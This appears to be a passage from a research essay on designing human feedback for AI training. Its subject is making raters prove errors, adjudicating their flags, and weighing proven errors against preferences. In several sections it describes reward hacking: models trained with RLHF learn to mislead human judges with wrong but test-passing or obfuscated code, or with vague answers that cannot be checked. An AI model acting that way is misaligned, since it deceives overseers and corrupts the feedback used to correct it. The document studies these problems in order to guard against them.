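Aggarwal and Hu's judges apply a more flexible standard. Tests can check what a careful reader would infer, such as how the same function handles closely related inputs, but they cannot require one valid choice among several. An adjudicator could similarly ask whether someone could do everything the user wanted and still fail the rater's test.

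People can still disagree when applying this standard. The tests for negative minutes would probably be fair under it, because minutes are closely related to the hours in the description, but Brand and Denain counted the task as flawed.

### Checking the expected answer

To catch wrong expected outputs, a developer can have two people separately write reference solutions from the request. If the solutions disagree on the rater's input, the adjudicator knows to check the expected output. For example, the rater's faulty loop returns 3 for [1,2,2,2,3], while a correct second solution returns 1.

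*BenchEvolver* (2026), a system that creates new programming problems, compares its reference solution with a simple solver written from the problem statement and with the answer of a language model given only the statement. When the three disagree, the system tries to repair the solver, the reference solution or the problem, and discards the problem after three failed attempts.

Suppose each reference solution has a 30% chance of being wrong, roughly the rate at which faulty simple solutions spoiled attempts in the REFUTE experiment. If two solutions err independently, both are wrong 9% of the time. They mislead the adjudicator only if they also give the same wrong answer. In practice their errors may not be independent, since two people who both count list positions from 1 instead of 0 will give the same wrong index.

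Two correct references can also mislead when a question has several right answers. If the user had asked for any position of x, two programs that scan from the left would both return position 1 for [1,2,2,2,3], and the original search's answer of position 2 would look wrong even though it is also correct. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by removing tasks with more than one acceptable output, but a developer can't remove such requests from ordinary use.

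Yu and colleagues had AI models write alternatives to the original fix, then loosened any test that rejected an alternative the models judged equivalent. They also used a model to look for tests that depended on details such as exact error messages. Wu and colleagues report that inspecting all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by hand still turned up 53 with new tests tied to the original fix, which the researchers then revised or removed.

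### Running the test again

Rerunning the demonstration on a clean machine catches failures caused by the rater's own computer. Such failures happen even in carefully prepared tests. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they do not run reliably on its machines. Some need network access, for instance, and others need incompatible versions of software.

The program that reads the test results can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues describe UTBoost, a project that repaired the software that interprets SWE-bench's test logs. The repair alone changed the verdicts on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified. Adjudicators should therefore see the actual output of a run, not only a "failed" result.

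Repeating a bad test doesn't make it fair, since someone who calls `first_index` a hundred times will get a hundred errors. Repetition can also lead an adjudicator to dismiss a real but intermittent error, such as one that occurs when two users save a file at the same moment. If an error appears in one run out of ten, there is a 73% chance that it won't appear in any of three repeat runs.

### A right of reply

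Before an accepted flag changes the label, the developer can show the demonstration to a rater who approved the output and ask whether the demonstration has a mistake. This helps most when the demonstration assumes a requirement that the request doesn't state, because the second rater has read the same request without making that assumption. In the example, any of the four raters who approved the output could answer the demand for an exception by pointing to the words "or -1 if absent".

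If replies halved the share of invalid proofs that adjudicators accept, from 10% to 5%, wrong labels in the five-rater example would fall from 81 to 61 per thousand. This assumes that replies never lead adjudicators to reject a valid proof. Raters who approved the output have a motive to defend their judgement, especially if their pay depends on it, so the developer should not penalise them for admitting a mistake. They may also share the first rater's misunderstanding.

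Some replies will reveal a disagreement without settling it. Wu and colleagues describe a study by Le and colleagues in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgements of each. All five judgements agreed for only 118 patches. An adjudicator should pass such a dispute to an expert or leave the label unchanged.

### Labels that can be reversed

Adjudicators will accept some bad proofs, so a developer should store each proof and the adjudicator's reasons with the label. Anyone who later finds a mistake can then have the original label restored, and the developer can look for other labels that depend on the same mistake. For example, if an adjudicator wrongly accepted a rater's demand for an exception, that rater may have made the same demand elsewhere.

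Aggarwal and Hu could retest the 2,186 patches without rerunning any AI coding system because the patches were still available. Counting the patches that passed the loosened tests as correct would give each of the top 30 systems 33 to 60 more solved tasks. They also cite a project that revised 102 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes DeepFact-Bench, whose developers update its labels and the reasons for them after an audit, before they score any models.

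A label is reversed only if someone questions it, which becomes less likely once the output has left the queue. Raters could receive a reward for overturning an old label, as they do for proving a new error. Correcting the label doesn't correct a reward model that has already learned from it. The developer would have to retrain the reward model and perhaps the language model too, so it makes sense to recheck doubtful proofs before training begins.

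## Errors that raters cannot prove

A rater may notice a real error but be unable to prove it. If no rater can prove the error, the verified-flag rule leaves the output labeled "correct", even if all five raters noticed it.

### What stands in the way of a proof

| Error | Example | What the rater can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | Advice on cleaning with bleach doesn't warn against mixing it with ammonia | That the response had to include the warning |
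| Poor tone or judgement | A message to a grieving colleague opens with a joke | That the joke is out of place, if the adjudicator likes it |
| Many small weaknesses | Every paragraph of an essay is slightly vague | One fault big enough to count as an error |
| Overconfidence | A response gives a new product a 95% chance of success | That 95% is too high |
| A flaw an expert senses but can't state | A translator feels that a contract clause is wrong but can't say why | The reason |
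| A claim with no source either way | A response says that a village bakery opened in 1931 | A record with another date |
| An error that takes days to prove | A program slowly uses up memory and crashes after a week | The crash, in the time available |

Raters could prove some of these errors with more time or money. A local archive may hold the bakery's first licence, and a developer can leave the program running for a week. Extra effort would do little to settle whether the joke is an error, because the rater and the adjudicator may disagree about what suits a grieving colleague. In that case, they lack the shared concepts that Laughlin and Ellis's first condition requires.

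A developer can make some omissions provable by writing the requirement into the guidelines. If the guidelines say that cleaning advice must warn about dangerous mixtures, the rater can quote that line when a response omits the warning. But no guidelines can list every necessary warning.

Raters can prove overconfidence from a large set of forecasts. If a hundred products are each given a 95% chance of success and only 60 succeed, the forecasts were too confident. A single failure shows almost nothing, since a product with a 95% chance of success still fails one time in twenty.

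The most troubling loss from requiring proof is an expert's unexplained doubt, because it may be the best evidence available. In *Debate update*, a 2020 account of experiments in which people debated hard questions before a judge, Barnes and Christiano argue that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could check. That confidence may rest on experience and specialist concepts instead of a chain of simple steps. Barnes and Christiano offer this as a judgement and did not measure how often it happens.

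Barnes and Christiano's debaters also made statements that were each true but misleading together, so the researchers let debaters dispute whether the statements supported the conclusion. A rater could do the same. Suppose a user asks whether a drug is safe for long-term use, and the response says, truthfully, that no patient in its trial had a serious side effect, but the trial lasted only two weeks. The rater could quote the true sentence, state the conclusion a reader would draw from it, and cite the length of the trial.

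### How many errors the rule misses

In the five-rater example, the verified-flag rule catches 79% of flawed outputs, but that figure assumes that raters can prove every error they notice. Suppose they can prove only 60% of errors, and that they notice the others just as often. The rule then catches

0.60 × 79% ≈ 48%

of flawed outputs. Wrong labels rise from 81 to 144 per thousand outputs, and 12% of the outputs labelled "correct" are flawed, up from about 5%.

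Majority rule, which needs no proof, still produces 174 wrong labels per thousand. The verified-flag rule produces fewer than that if raters can prove 60% of errors, but more if they can prove fewer than about 41%. The share they can prove surely varies by task, and would be high for short programs and low for letters of condolence. It may also be lower in medicine, where even Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators sometimes needed more research.

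### What a model might learn from the labels

Training on these labels could widen the gap. A reward model would learn to penalise the errors that raters prove and ignore the rest, so it would not reward the language model for avoiding the rest.

The mix of errors would change even if the model made no more unprovable errors than before. Of the 200 flawed outputs in the example, 120 have a provable error and 80 don't. If training removed three-quarters of the provable ones, 30 would remain alongside the 80. The number of flawed outputs would fall from 200 to 110, but the verified-flag rule would catch only 22% of those 110.

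The model might also replace errors that raters can prove with errors they cannot. If a response says that a company started in 1998, a rater can look up the date, but if it says "some decades ago", the rater has no date to look up. A model could therefore earn a better score by being vague when the user needed the year. Leaving out a drug's dose would likewise be safer for the model's score than getting it wrong.

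The evidence for this argument is indirect, and some of it concerns automated checkers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect checkers in training, finds that random mistakes by the checker mostly slow learning. Mistakes that the model can learn to trigger are worse, because they can stop its progress or make its performance collapse. It seems that a model could learn to be vague. The review also describes a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. However, most such figures come from fixed collections of outputs, and the review notes that researchers have not directly measured how often a model finds exploitable gaps while it trains.

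Missed errors can harm a model even if it doesn't exploit the checker. *ContextRL* (2026) trained a vision-language model on sets of 50,000 responses, of which up to 30% had passed as correct despite errors. As that share rose, the model did worse on most benchmarks, especially those that test reasoning. It learned by imitating the responses, so the effect on a model trained with a reward model could be larger or smaller. The paper also found that a checker with more reference information caught more of these errors, which suggests that some errors are unprovable only because the checker lacks the right material.

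### Wrong programs that pass the raters' tests

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human judges to study this problem. In a pilot, people judging programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded a small coding model for passing the two simplest tests for each coding problem, which in effect penalised only errors that people would easily find.

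Ten students then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The share of programs they approved was 14 percentage points higher after the training than before, though the share that were correct barely rose. The share of wrong programs they approved rose from 30% to 48%. They spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests after the training, so they weren't trying less hard.

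Before the training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterwards some passed all three to five of the student's tests. The wrong programs also became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so the students had to rely on tests.

Those errors were provable, because the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem, exposed them. But the students couldn't find a failing input in ten minutes, so they would have had nothing to submit under the verified-flag rule. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being fully correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

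The researchers found a similar effect with questions about long stories. A model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and people had three minutes to decide which was right. After the model was trained, people accepted 65% of its wrong answers in one version of the experiment, up from 41%, and 70% in another, up from 47%.

Later work casts serious doubt on the story results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length. In more than 86% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. Under these conditions the model could not learn to answer correctly, and may have learned to be persuasive instead.

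They repeated one version of the story experiment with the full text, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely rose above chance, but it no longer fell while the reward increased. Wen and colleagues had told them that the limits were deliberate, to imitate raters who don't have time to read everything.

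Chandna and colleagues found that roughly a third of the programming problems had been cut short, and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, so the programming result hasn't been overturned, but it is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2024. The critics accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and add that this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions.

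### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A rater may know that a conclusion is wrong without being able to say where the argument for it fails. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. They found it while testing debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two debaters break their arguments into smaller and smaller claims, and a judge decides whether one of the smallest is true.

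A simple example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it has factors other than 1 and itself, but finding them is far too hard. A dishonest debater claims that no such factors exist, because there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could tell which for every X could factor the number.

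The verified-flag rule can work for this example because a rater can prove the conclusion wrong with the quick test, so nobody needs to find the bad step. Barnes and Christiano don't expect the example to defeat debate either. The problem arises when the reason for rejecting the conclusion is also hard to demonstrate, such as a physicist's intuition about how an iceberg behaves.

Barnes and Christiano describe a method for building such arguments. The debater starts with an answer to defend and picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. After many rounds, either the claim being defended is true or the debater has accumulated false claims from which almost anything follows. As far as they could tell, this worked for every physics question they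 had been studying.

Random checks rarely expose the flaw. If one of an argument's hundred steps is false, someone who checks five at random has a 5% chance of finding it. Distrusting all long arguments doesn't help, because honest ones are long too. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments that each had around 30 claims, with less than half of the detail filled in. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 claims should be only 74% sure that they all hold, if the chances of error are independent.

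The verified-flag rule puts the burden of finding the flaw on the critic. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, move that burden to the side that makes the argument. Their proposal works as follows:

1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.

2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.

3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether the figure is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn.

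4. A person judges the last and smallest claim. The prover gains if the estimator's figures turn out to be wrong, or inconsistent between rounds, in the direction that the prover predicted.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which, so the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, and the estimator is then off by only ten percentage points. After another similar round, it is off by about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw no one can find.

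The guarantee that an honest prover can win depends on the prover being able to answer correctly every subclaim it might have to defend. It also depends on the argument being stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims can't overturn the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must change with a probability of at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ.

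Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the conclusion is that most of them did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all hold has a ρ of 100. The number of debates needed before training has a useful signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about a thousand debates when ρ is 4 and about ten billion when ρ is 100.

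If the only argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but it excludes much careful reasoning. The guarantees hold only on average over many questions, and they don't correct for systematic errors by the human judge. The estimator may also need much more computation, since the bound on its work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten.

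Brown-Cohen and colleagues' response to the obfuscated-arguments problem is still mathematical, because they leave experiments with language models to future work. The first version of their main theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly, but three of the authors found and repaired the error.

### When people judge worse for giving reasons

Asking for a reason can also change what a rater thinks. In 1991, the psychologists Wilson and Schooler had people taste jams, and asked some of them to think about why they liked or disliked each one. According to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a teaching account of the experiment, people who had not analysed their reasons had preferences close to experts' ratings, while people who had analysed them agreed with the experts much less. Wilson and Schooler suggested that people who looked for reasons had focused on features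 that were easy to notice but irrelevant.

In a follow-up, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) narrow the claim, arguing that reasons are most likely to change people's attitudes when they know little about the subject, when their feelings and beliefs conflict, or when a contrary reason happens to come to mind. They also point out that a changed attitude isn't necessarily worse.

The follow-up came from Wilson's own group, so it is not an independent replication. The *Registered Replication Report* on a 1990 experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler concerns a related effect, in which describing a face in words makes it harder to recognise. Participants in that experiment gave descriptions, not reasons, so repeating it can't confirm the jam result.

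The jam experiment probably has little bearing on the binary search, where the rater's reason is a list that anyone can test the code on, but it matters more for tone. A rater who dislikes the message to the grieving colleague may blame its length because length is easy to describe, and then judge the message on that basis. Developers shouldn't require raters to demonstrate errors of tone, and they can reduce this risk by recording the rater's overall impression before asking for reasons.

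### Making the response support its claims

Prover-estimator debate suggests one remedy for ordinary labelling. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a code reviewer who can't find a bug but can tell where bugs are likely, and asks the programmer for tests. A developer could similarly require responses to include evidence and label a claim without it "unsupported", which is weaker than "contains an error". The bakery claim would then need a source, and the 95% forecast would need a calculation or a record of similar products.

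Requiring evidence for every claim doesn't help with the joke or the missing warning about ammonia. It also penalises some true claims, which would have included many of Liu and Zhao's inadequately cited notes. Requiring evidence only for claims that the user will rely on would penalise fewer true claims.

Accepting "no source" as an objection also makes frivolous flags easier to file. A rater can write it beside any sentence, even "Paris is the capital of France", and a literal-minded adjudicator would have to agree. A developer shouldn't pay for such flags. A program can list the claims without citations, and the developer can reward raters for showing that a cited source doesn't support its claim, which requires them to read the source.

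### Recording unproven concerns as lower confidence

A developer can leave the label at "correct" but record how many raters had concerns they couldn't prove. In the example where raters can prove 60% of errors, the outputs without a proven error divide as follows. The figures treat every flag that failed to convince the adjudicator as a concern.

| Unproven concerns | Outputs per thousand | Share that are flawed |
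| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 506 | 7% |
| One | 269 | 12% |
| Two | 72 | 35% |
| Three or more | 18 | 72% |

An output with two concerns could enter the training data as 65% likely to be correct. This keeps information that the verified-flag rule throws away. But if the developer gives doubtful outputs very little weight, the model learns little from the difficult cases.

One frivolous concern does limited damage here because it moves an output only from 7% to 12%. But filing concerns takes almost no effort, and a rater who files one on every output makes the count less informative. Not paying for concerns removes the financial motive to do this. The developer can also use known-truth items to identify raters who file concerns to look diligent, since they will flag sound items as often as flawed ones, and then ignore their concerns.

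### Sending concerns to an expert

An expert can sometimes explain a problem that the rater only sensed, or has time to run the program for a week. At the earlier rate of $40 per output, sending experts every output with at least two unproven concerns would cost about $360 per 100 outputs. They would review nine outputs, of which about four are flawed. Sending every output with any concern would cost about $1,440 for 36 outputs, of which seven are flawed, but only this option helps a rater who is alone in raising a concern.

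The expert's verdict may be only a better-informed opinion. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of which did not report in their methods how closely annotators agreed. A developer who relies on experts should have two of them separately judge some of the same outputs. If they often disagree, a single expert's opinion shouldn't decide the label.

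Frivolous concerns are most expensive under this remedy, because each one could cost $40 instead of the $6.10 for an ordinary check. A limit like the one on challenges in baseball would control this expense. If each of five raters could send at most three outputs per 100 to an expert, the expert checks would cost at most $600 per 100 outputs.

### Voting on matters of judgement

A developer can ask every rater the same question about tone, style or overall usefulness and record the majority answer or a grade. This also works for an essay with many small weaknesses, because raters can give it a low grade without naming one decisive fault.

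A frivolous objection has little effect here. If four raters give the tone 4 out of 5 and another gives it 1, the average falls to 3.4 and the median stays at 4. An objection from the only translator who senses a flaw in the contract has just as little effect, so such a case should go to an expert.

Grades can be unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in one dataset, identical content received ratings across the entire scale. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people compared texts, the experimenter secretly swapped some of their choices, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. A developer can ask raters to grade some outputs again a few weeks later, without showing the earlier grades, and drop questions on which raters often contradict themselves.

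A vote can also serve as a fallback for factual errors that nobody can prove. Suppose an output counts as flawed if the adjudicator accepts a demonstration or at least three of the five raters flag it. If 60% of errors are provable, adding the vote raises the share of flawed outputs caught from 48% to 54% and reduces wrong labels from 144 to 136 per thousand. The gain is small because three raters rarely notice the same subtle error. One rater can't trigger the fallback with a frivolous flag, but three who coordinate can, so the developer should keep raters from seeing one another's concerns.

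## Whether any proven error should override a preference

One proven error is enough to label a response "contains an error", but whether response A is better than response B depends on both responses and on everything the user might care about, including how clearly each one is written. A proven error in A is a reason to choose B, but perhaps not a sufficient one. A developer who collects proven errors therefore still has to decide when they should override raters' preferences.

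### Two flawed searches

Suppose response A is the ordinary binary search, which can return an occurrence after the first when x repeats. Response B narrows the list to one element before checking whether that element is x.

```
def find(a, x):
    low, high = 0, len(a) - 1
    while low < high:
        mid = (low + high) // 2
        if a[mid] < x:
            low = mid + 1
        else:
            high = mid
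    return low if a[low] == x else -1
```

For [1,2,2,2,3] and x = 2, B correctly returns 1. But on an empty list, its last line reads an element that doesn't exist, so B crashes instead of returning -1. One rater proves the error in A, another proves the error in B, and the adjudicator accepts both proofs. Most raters prefer A because its explanation is clearer.

The developer could settle the comparison in at least four ways:

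- **Any proven error loses.** A response with a proven error loses to one without. If both have one, neither wins.
- **Only serious errors count.** A response with a serious error loses to one without. Otherwise, the raters' preference decides.
- **Weighted totals.** Each serious error costs five points and each minor error costs one. The response with fewer points wins.
- **Correctness first, then style.** A response without a proven error beats one with. If both have one, or neither does, the better-written response wins.

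The results depend on how serious the errors are. The adjudicator might call A's error serious because the user asked for the first occurrence, and B's error minor because this user's lists are never empty.

| Proven errors | Raters prefer | Any error loses | Only serious errors | Weighted totals | Correctness, then style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: repeats (serious). B: crash (minor) | A | No winner | B | B, 1 point to 5 | A |
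| The same, plus five minor slips in B's explanation | A | No winner | B | A, 5 points to 6 | A |
| A: repeats (serious). B: crash (serious) | A | No winner | A | Tie, 5 points each | A |
| A: none, after a repair. B: repaired, but its explanation gives a wrong date (minor) | B | A | B | A, 0 points to 1 | A |

When both responses are flawed, the any-error rule produces no winner. The developer can drop such pairs, but that removes the requests on which the model fails most often, which may be the ones it most needs to learn from. Putting correctness before style produces a winner but treats all errors as equally bad, so A wins for its clear explanation even though it fails at the main thing the user asked for. Comparing the severity of the errors before considering style would fix this.

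With weighted totals, small faults add up, so five slips in B's explanation outweigh the fact that its code does what the user wanted and A's doesn't. Ignoring minor errors avoids this, but the label then depends on which errors the adjudicator considers minor. If the user's lists are sometimes empty, B's crash becomes serious and the label switches from B to A. Even then, B's error is arguably less harmful, because the programmer will notice a crash but may not question the plausible index that A returns.

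In the five-rater example, where 20% of outputs are flawed, the any-error rule would decide about 32% of comparisons. In another 4%, both responses would have an accepted flag, and in 64% neither would. When the rule decides, it picks a sound response over a flawed one 76% of the time. In 19% of these decisions, both responses are sound and the adjudicator has accepted a false flag, so the rule may overturn a good preference. These figures assume that the two responses fail independently, but a hard request will often cause both to fail.

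### Errors that preferences overlook

The main argument for an override is that people give too little weight to factual errors when they choose which output they prefer overall. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had one group of crowdworkers check AI outputs for ten kinds of error while another group scored their overall quality from 1 to 5. They estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less.

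An assertive tone also made errors harder for crowdworkers to notice. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority, and checked a sample of the outputs themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive outputs. Outputs that seemed more assertive also tended to get higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68).

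These results come from models of the Llama 2 generation. The people who scored quality may have missed the factual errors, or they may have noticed them and not minded much. The experiment can't show which happened, because other people marked the errors. An override corrects an oversight if the raters missed the errors, but it replaces their priorities with the developer's if they noticed them and didn't much mind.

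More recent work suggests that people who judge translations quickly miss many errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), 13 professional translators assessed English-to-Russian translations from WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems. They spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each passage and found an average of 4.66 errors. WMT's own annotators had spent 34 seconds and found 0.65. A third group, which used WMT's method but had stricter language requirements, took about two and a half minutes and found 3.34. The groups differed in skill as well as time, but someone who prefers a translation after 34 seconds probably hasn't seen most of its errors.

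Careful experts can also value things other than a low error count. Popov and colleagues used the translators' ratings and marked errors to calculate an overall score and a weighted error total for each translation. The human translation had the best overall score, 83.9 out of 100, compared with 80.6 for the AI model Claude 3.5, but it came third on weighted errors, just behind Claude. This result depends partly on the researchers' formula, which averaged separate ratings for accuracy and fluency to get the overall score. Still, the translators had marked the errors themselves, so they can't have overlooked them when they gave their ratings.

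Preferences may also be less settled than they look. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked 33 students to rate AI responses one at a time and, on another occasion, to choose between the same responses in pairs. A student's separate ratings implied the same choice as their direct comparison only 60% of the time, though most mismatches involved a tie in one of the two formats. Students expressed no preference in a fifth of the direct comparisons, and a proven error could decide those cases without overriding a preference.

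### Trivial errors and long answers

If any proven error makes a response lose, an error that the user would never notice can decide the comparison. In the last row of the table, B loses because its explanation contains a wrong date, even though the raters preferred B and both programs work. Raters who know the rule have a reason to keep looking until they find something, as curl's reporters did.

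Long answers also give raters more to attack. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − 0.98^n

If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with five claims has a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 40 claims has a 55% chance. When the two are compared, there is a 50% chance that only the long answer contains an error and a 4% chance that only the short one does. If raters find and prove every error, the rule will favor the short answer about 12 times as often as the long one, even though the claims in both are equally reliable. To have the same 10% chance of containing an error, the long answer would need an error rate of 0.25% per claim, one-eighth that of the short answer.

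The short answer may be better if the user wanted a quick reply. But if the user needed all 40 facts, it leaves out 35 of them, and raters often can't prove weaknesses such as omissions. A model trained on such labels could learn to say less. Hosking and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect. When they told models to write cautiously, their own checks found fewer factual errors, but they noted that these outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

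Raters may also overlook more errors in a long answer, which would reduce the bias. Nobody should rely on that, though, because it would make the rule work better when raters are less thorough.

One remedy is to divide the penalty by the length of the answer. *LQM* (2026), a method for scoring translations, subtracts the penalty points per word from 1 and multiplies by 100, with a minimum score of zero. A five-point error in a 50-word text gives a score of 90, while the same error in a 200-word text gives 97.5. This is fairer to long answers but rewards padding, because a model could raise its score from 90 to 97.5 by adding 150 words of error-free filler. In a very short text, one error can ruin the score. The European Parliament also divides penalties by length when it grades translations, but it treats any sample shorter than 1,500 characters as if it had 1,500.

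People seem to judge a translation more by how many errors it has than by how densely they occur. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) introduced a method in which annotators mark the errors in a translation and then give it an overall score. Their scores followed the number of errors more closely than the number divided by length.

Counting only serious errors reduces the damage in a different way, by making the rule decide fewer comparisons. If one error in ten is serious, the chance of a serious error is 8% for the 40-claim answer and 1% for the five-claim answer. The long answer is still about eight times as likely to have one, but the rule now rejects it in favour of the short one in about 8% of comparisons instead of 50%, and the raters' preference settles most of the rest.

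### How translators weigh errors

Translation researchers have long turned lists of errors into scores. Many use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework in which annotators highlight each error and record its type and severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) set the scoring weights that many researchers still use.

| Error | Penalty points |
| --- | --- |
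| Passage too garbled to pick out individual errors | 25 |
| Major | 5 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Minor punctuation | 0.1 |
| Neutral, such as a reviewer's preferred style | 0 |

A major error, such as leaving out the comma in "Let's eat, grandma", may confuse or mislead the reader because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in a prominent place. A minor error, such as an unusual style of quotation mark, is one readers would notice but not be misled by. To keep long passages from collecting too many points, annotators mark only the five most severe errors in each.

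Freitag and colleagues set the five-to-one ratio without measuring harm to readers. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping the ranking of translation systems stable and telling the systems apart. The ratio also seems to match people's judgement fairly well, since the weights that best predicted the overall scores in *Error Span Annotation* were 4.8 for a major error and 1 for a minor one.

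Researchers agree less about errors worse than major. Freitag and colleagues dropped the "critical" level used in many versions of MQM, because what counts as critical often depends on how people will use the translation. Versions that keep it assign very different weights. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) gives a critical error 10 points, *LQM* gives it 25, and the older guidelines that Freitag and colleagues describe recommended 100. If one response has a single critical error and another has 12 minor ones, the first wins when a critical error counts for 10 points but loses when it counts for 25.

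A translation can also get a good total score despite a dangerous error. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) graded AI translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. Six passed on their total scores but failed under an added rule that any critical error means failure. A developer could likewise let critical errors override everything else and use weighted totals for the rest.

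Schemes differ in how many levels of severity they use. *REBEAL* (2026) uses Freitag and colleagues' weights and counts critical errors as major. Other schemes have more levels, and Popov and colleagues use five because they consider two too crude. The WMT guidelines described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) have four, with the lower two counted as minor and the upper two as major. OpenAI's screeners also rated SWE-bench tasks from 0 to 3, but only the step from 1 to 2 affected whether a task stayed. Extra levels help when someone adds up the points, but they make no difference to a threshold rule, which depends only on whether an error is above the line.

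### Who decides how serious an error is

Annotators often disagree about severity. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared the errors that different annotators marked in the same translations, using a score that is 1 if two annotators mark the same errors and 0 if they have none in common. In data from WMT's 2023 evaluation, the score was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. In data from 2025, collected with a simpler method, it was 0.32 for major errors and 0.23 for minor ones.

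But these figures combine disagreement about severity with disagreement about whether there is an error at all. Even when Almaghout and colleagues ignored severity, the scores were only 0.51 and 0.45. An adjudicator grading an error a rater has already proven doesn't have to decide whether it is an error, so the grades should be more consistent than these figures indicate.

Clear instructions may help more than a finer scale. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic in the 2025 data were in standard Arabic instead. Annotators had instructions to give a translation in the wrong variety a score of zero, and their scores for this language agreed almost perfectly, while agreement was poor for nearly every other language. A developer could write similar rules for common errors, such as "a wrong drug dose is always serious".

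No such list can cover everything, because an error's severity depends on the user. Cecil and Freedman told their doctors to count a nonexistent publication as a minor inaccuracy, which makes sense for a patient who will never look it up. But for a student who cites the publication in an essay, it could be the worst error in the answer.

Some people are also stricter than others. Freitag and colleagues gave six professionals similar mixes of Chinese-to-English translations, and the strictest averaged 6.27 penalty points per passage while the most lenient averaged 3.50. If a strict adjudicator grades response A and a lenient one grades response B, A may lose for that reason alone, so the same person should grade both. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) supports this approach. Its annotators marked two translations side by side, which made their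 comparisons and their marking of errors more consistent, according to Almaghout and colleagues.

The rater who flags an error shouldn't also grade its severity. Curl's reporters habitually overstated severity, and raters comparing two responses have another reason to do so, since a rater who prefers B can help it win by exaggerating A's error. Under MQM's weights, calling a minor error major adds four points, as much as proving four more minor errors, and takes no extra work. The adjudicator should grade severity instead, without knowing which response the raters preferred.

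### When a preference should stand

Whether a proof should overrule a preference also depends on why the developer asked for the preference. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have authority to decide a question because they represent the public. Coyne doesn't discuss proofs of error, but the distinction helps show what a proof can settle.

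Coyne recommends treating raters' judgements as evidence on factual questions, such as whether a response gives the right dose of a drug, so a proven error should override them. If four raters prefer the response with the wrong dose, that is some evidence that the dose is right, but a reliable source that gives a different dose is much stronger evidence that it is wrong. Raters can also provide evidence about community standards, such as whether people find a phrase offensive, and a mistaken date elsewhere in the response doesn't affect that evidence.

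Coyne thinks raters should mostly extend the designers' judgement on matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. The designers can then overrule the raters, with or without a proven error. If the designers would accept a small mistake in exchange for a clearer explanation, the rule should let raters do the same.

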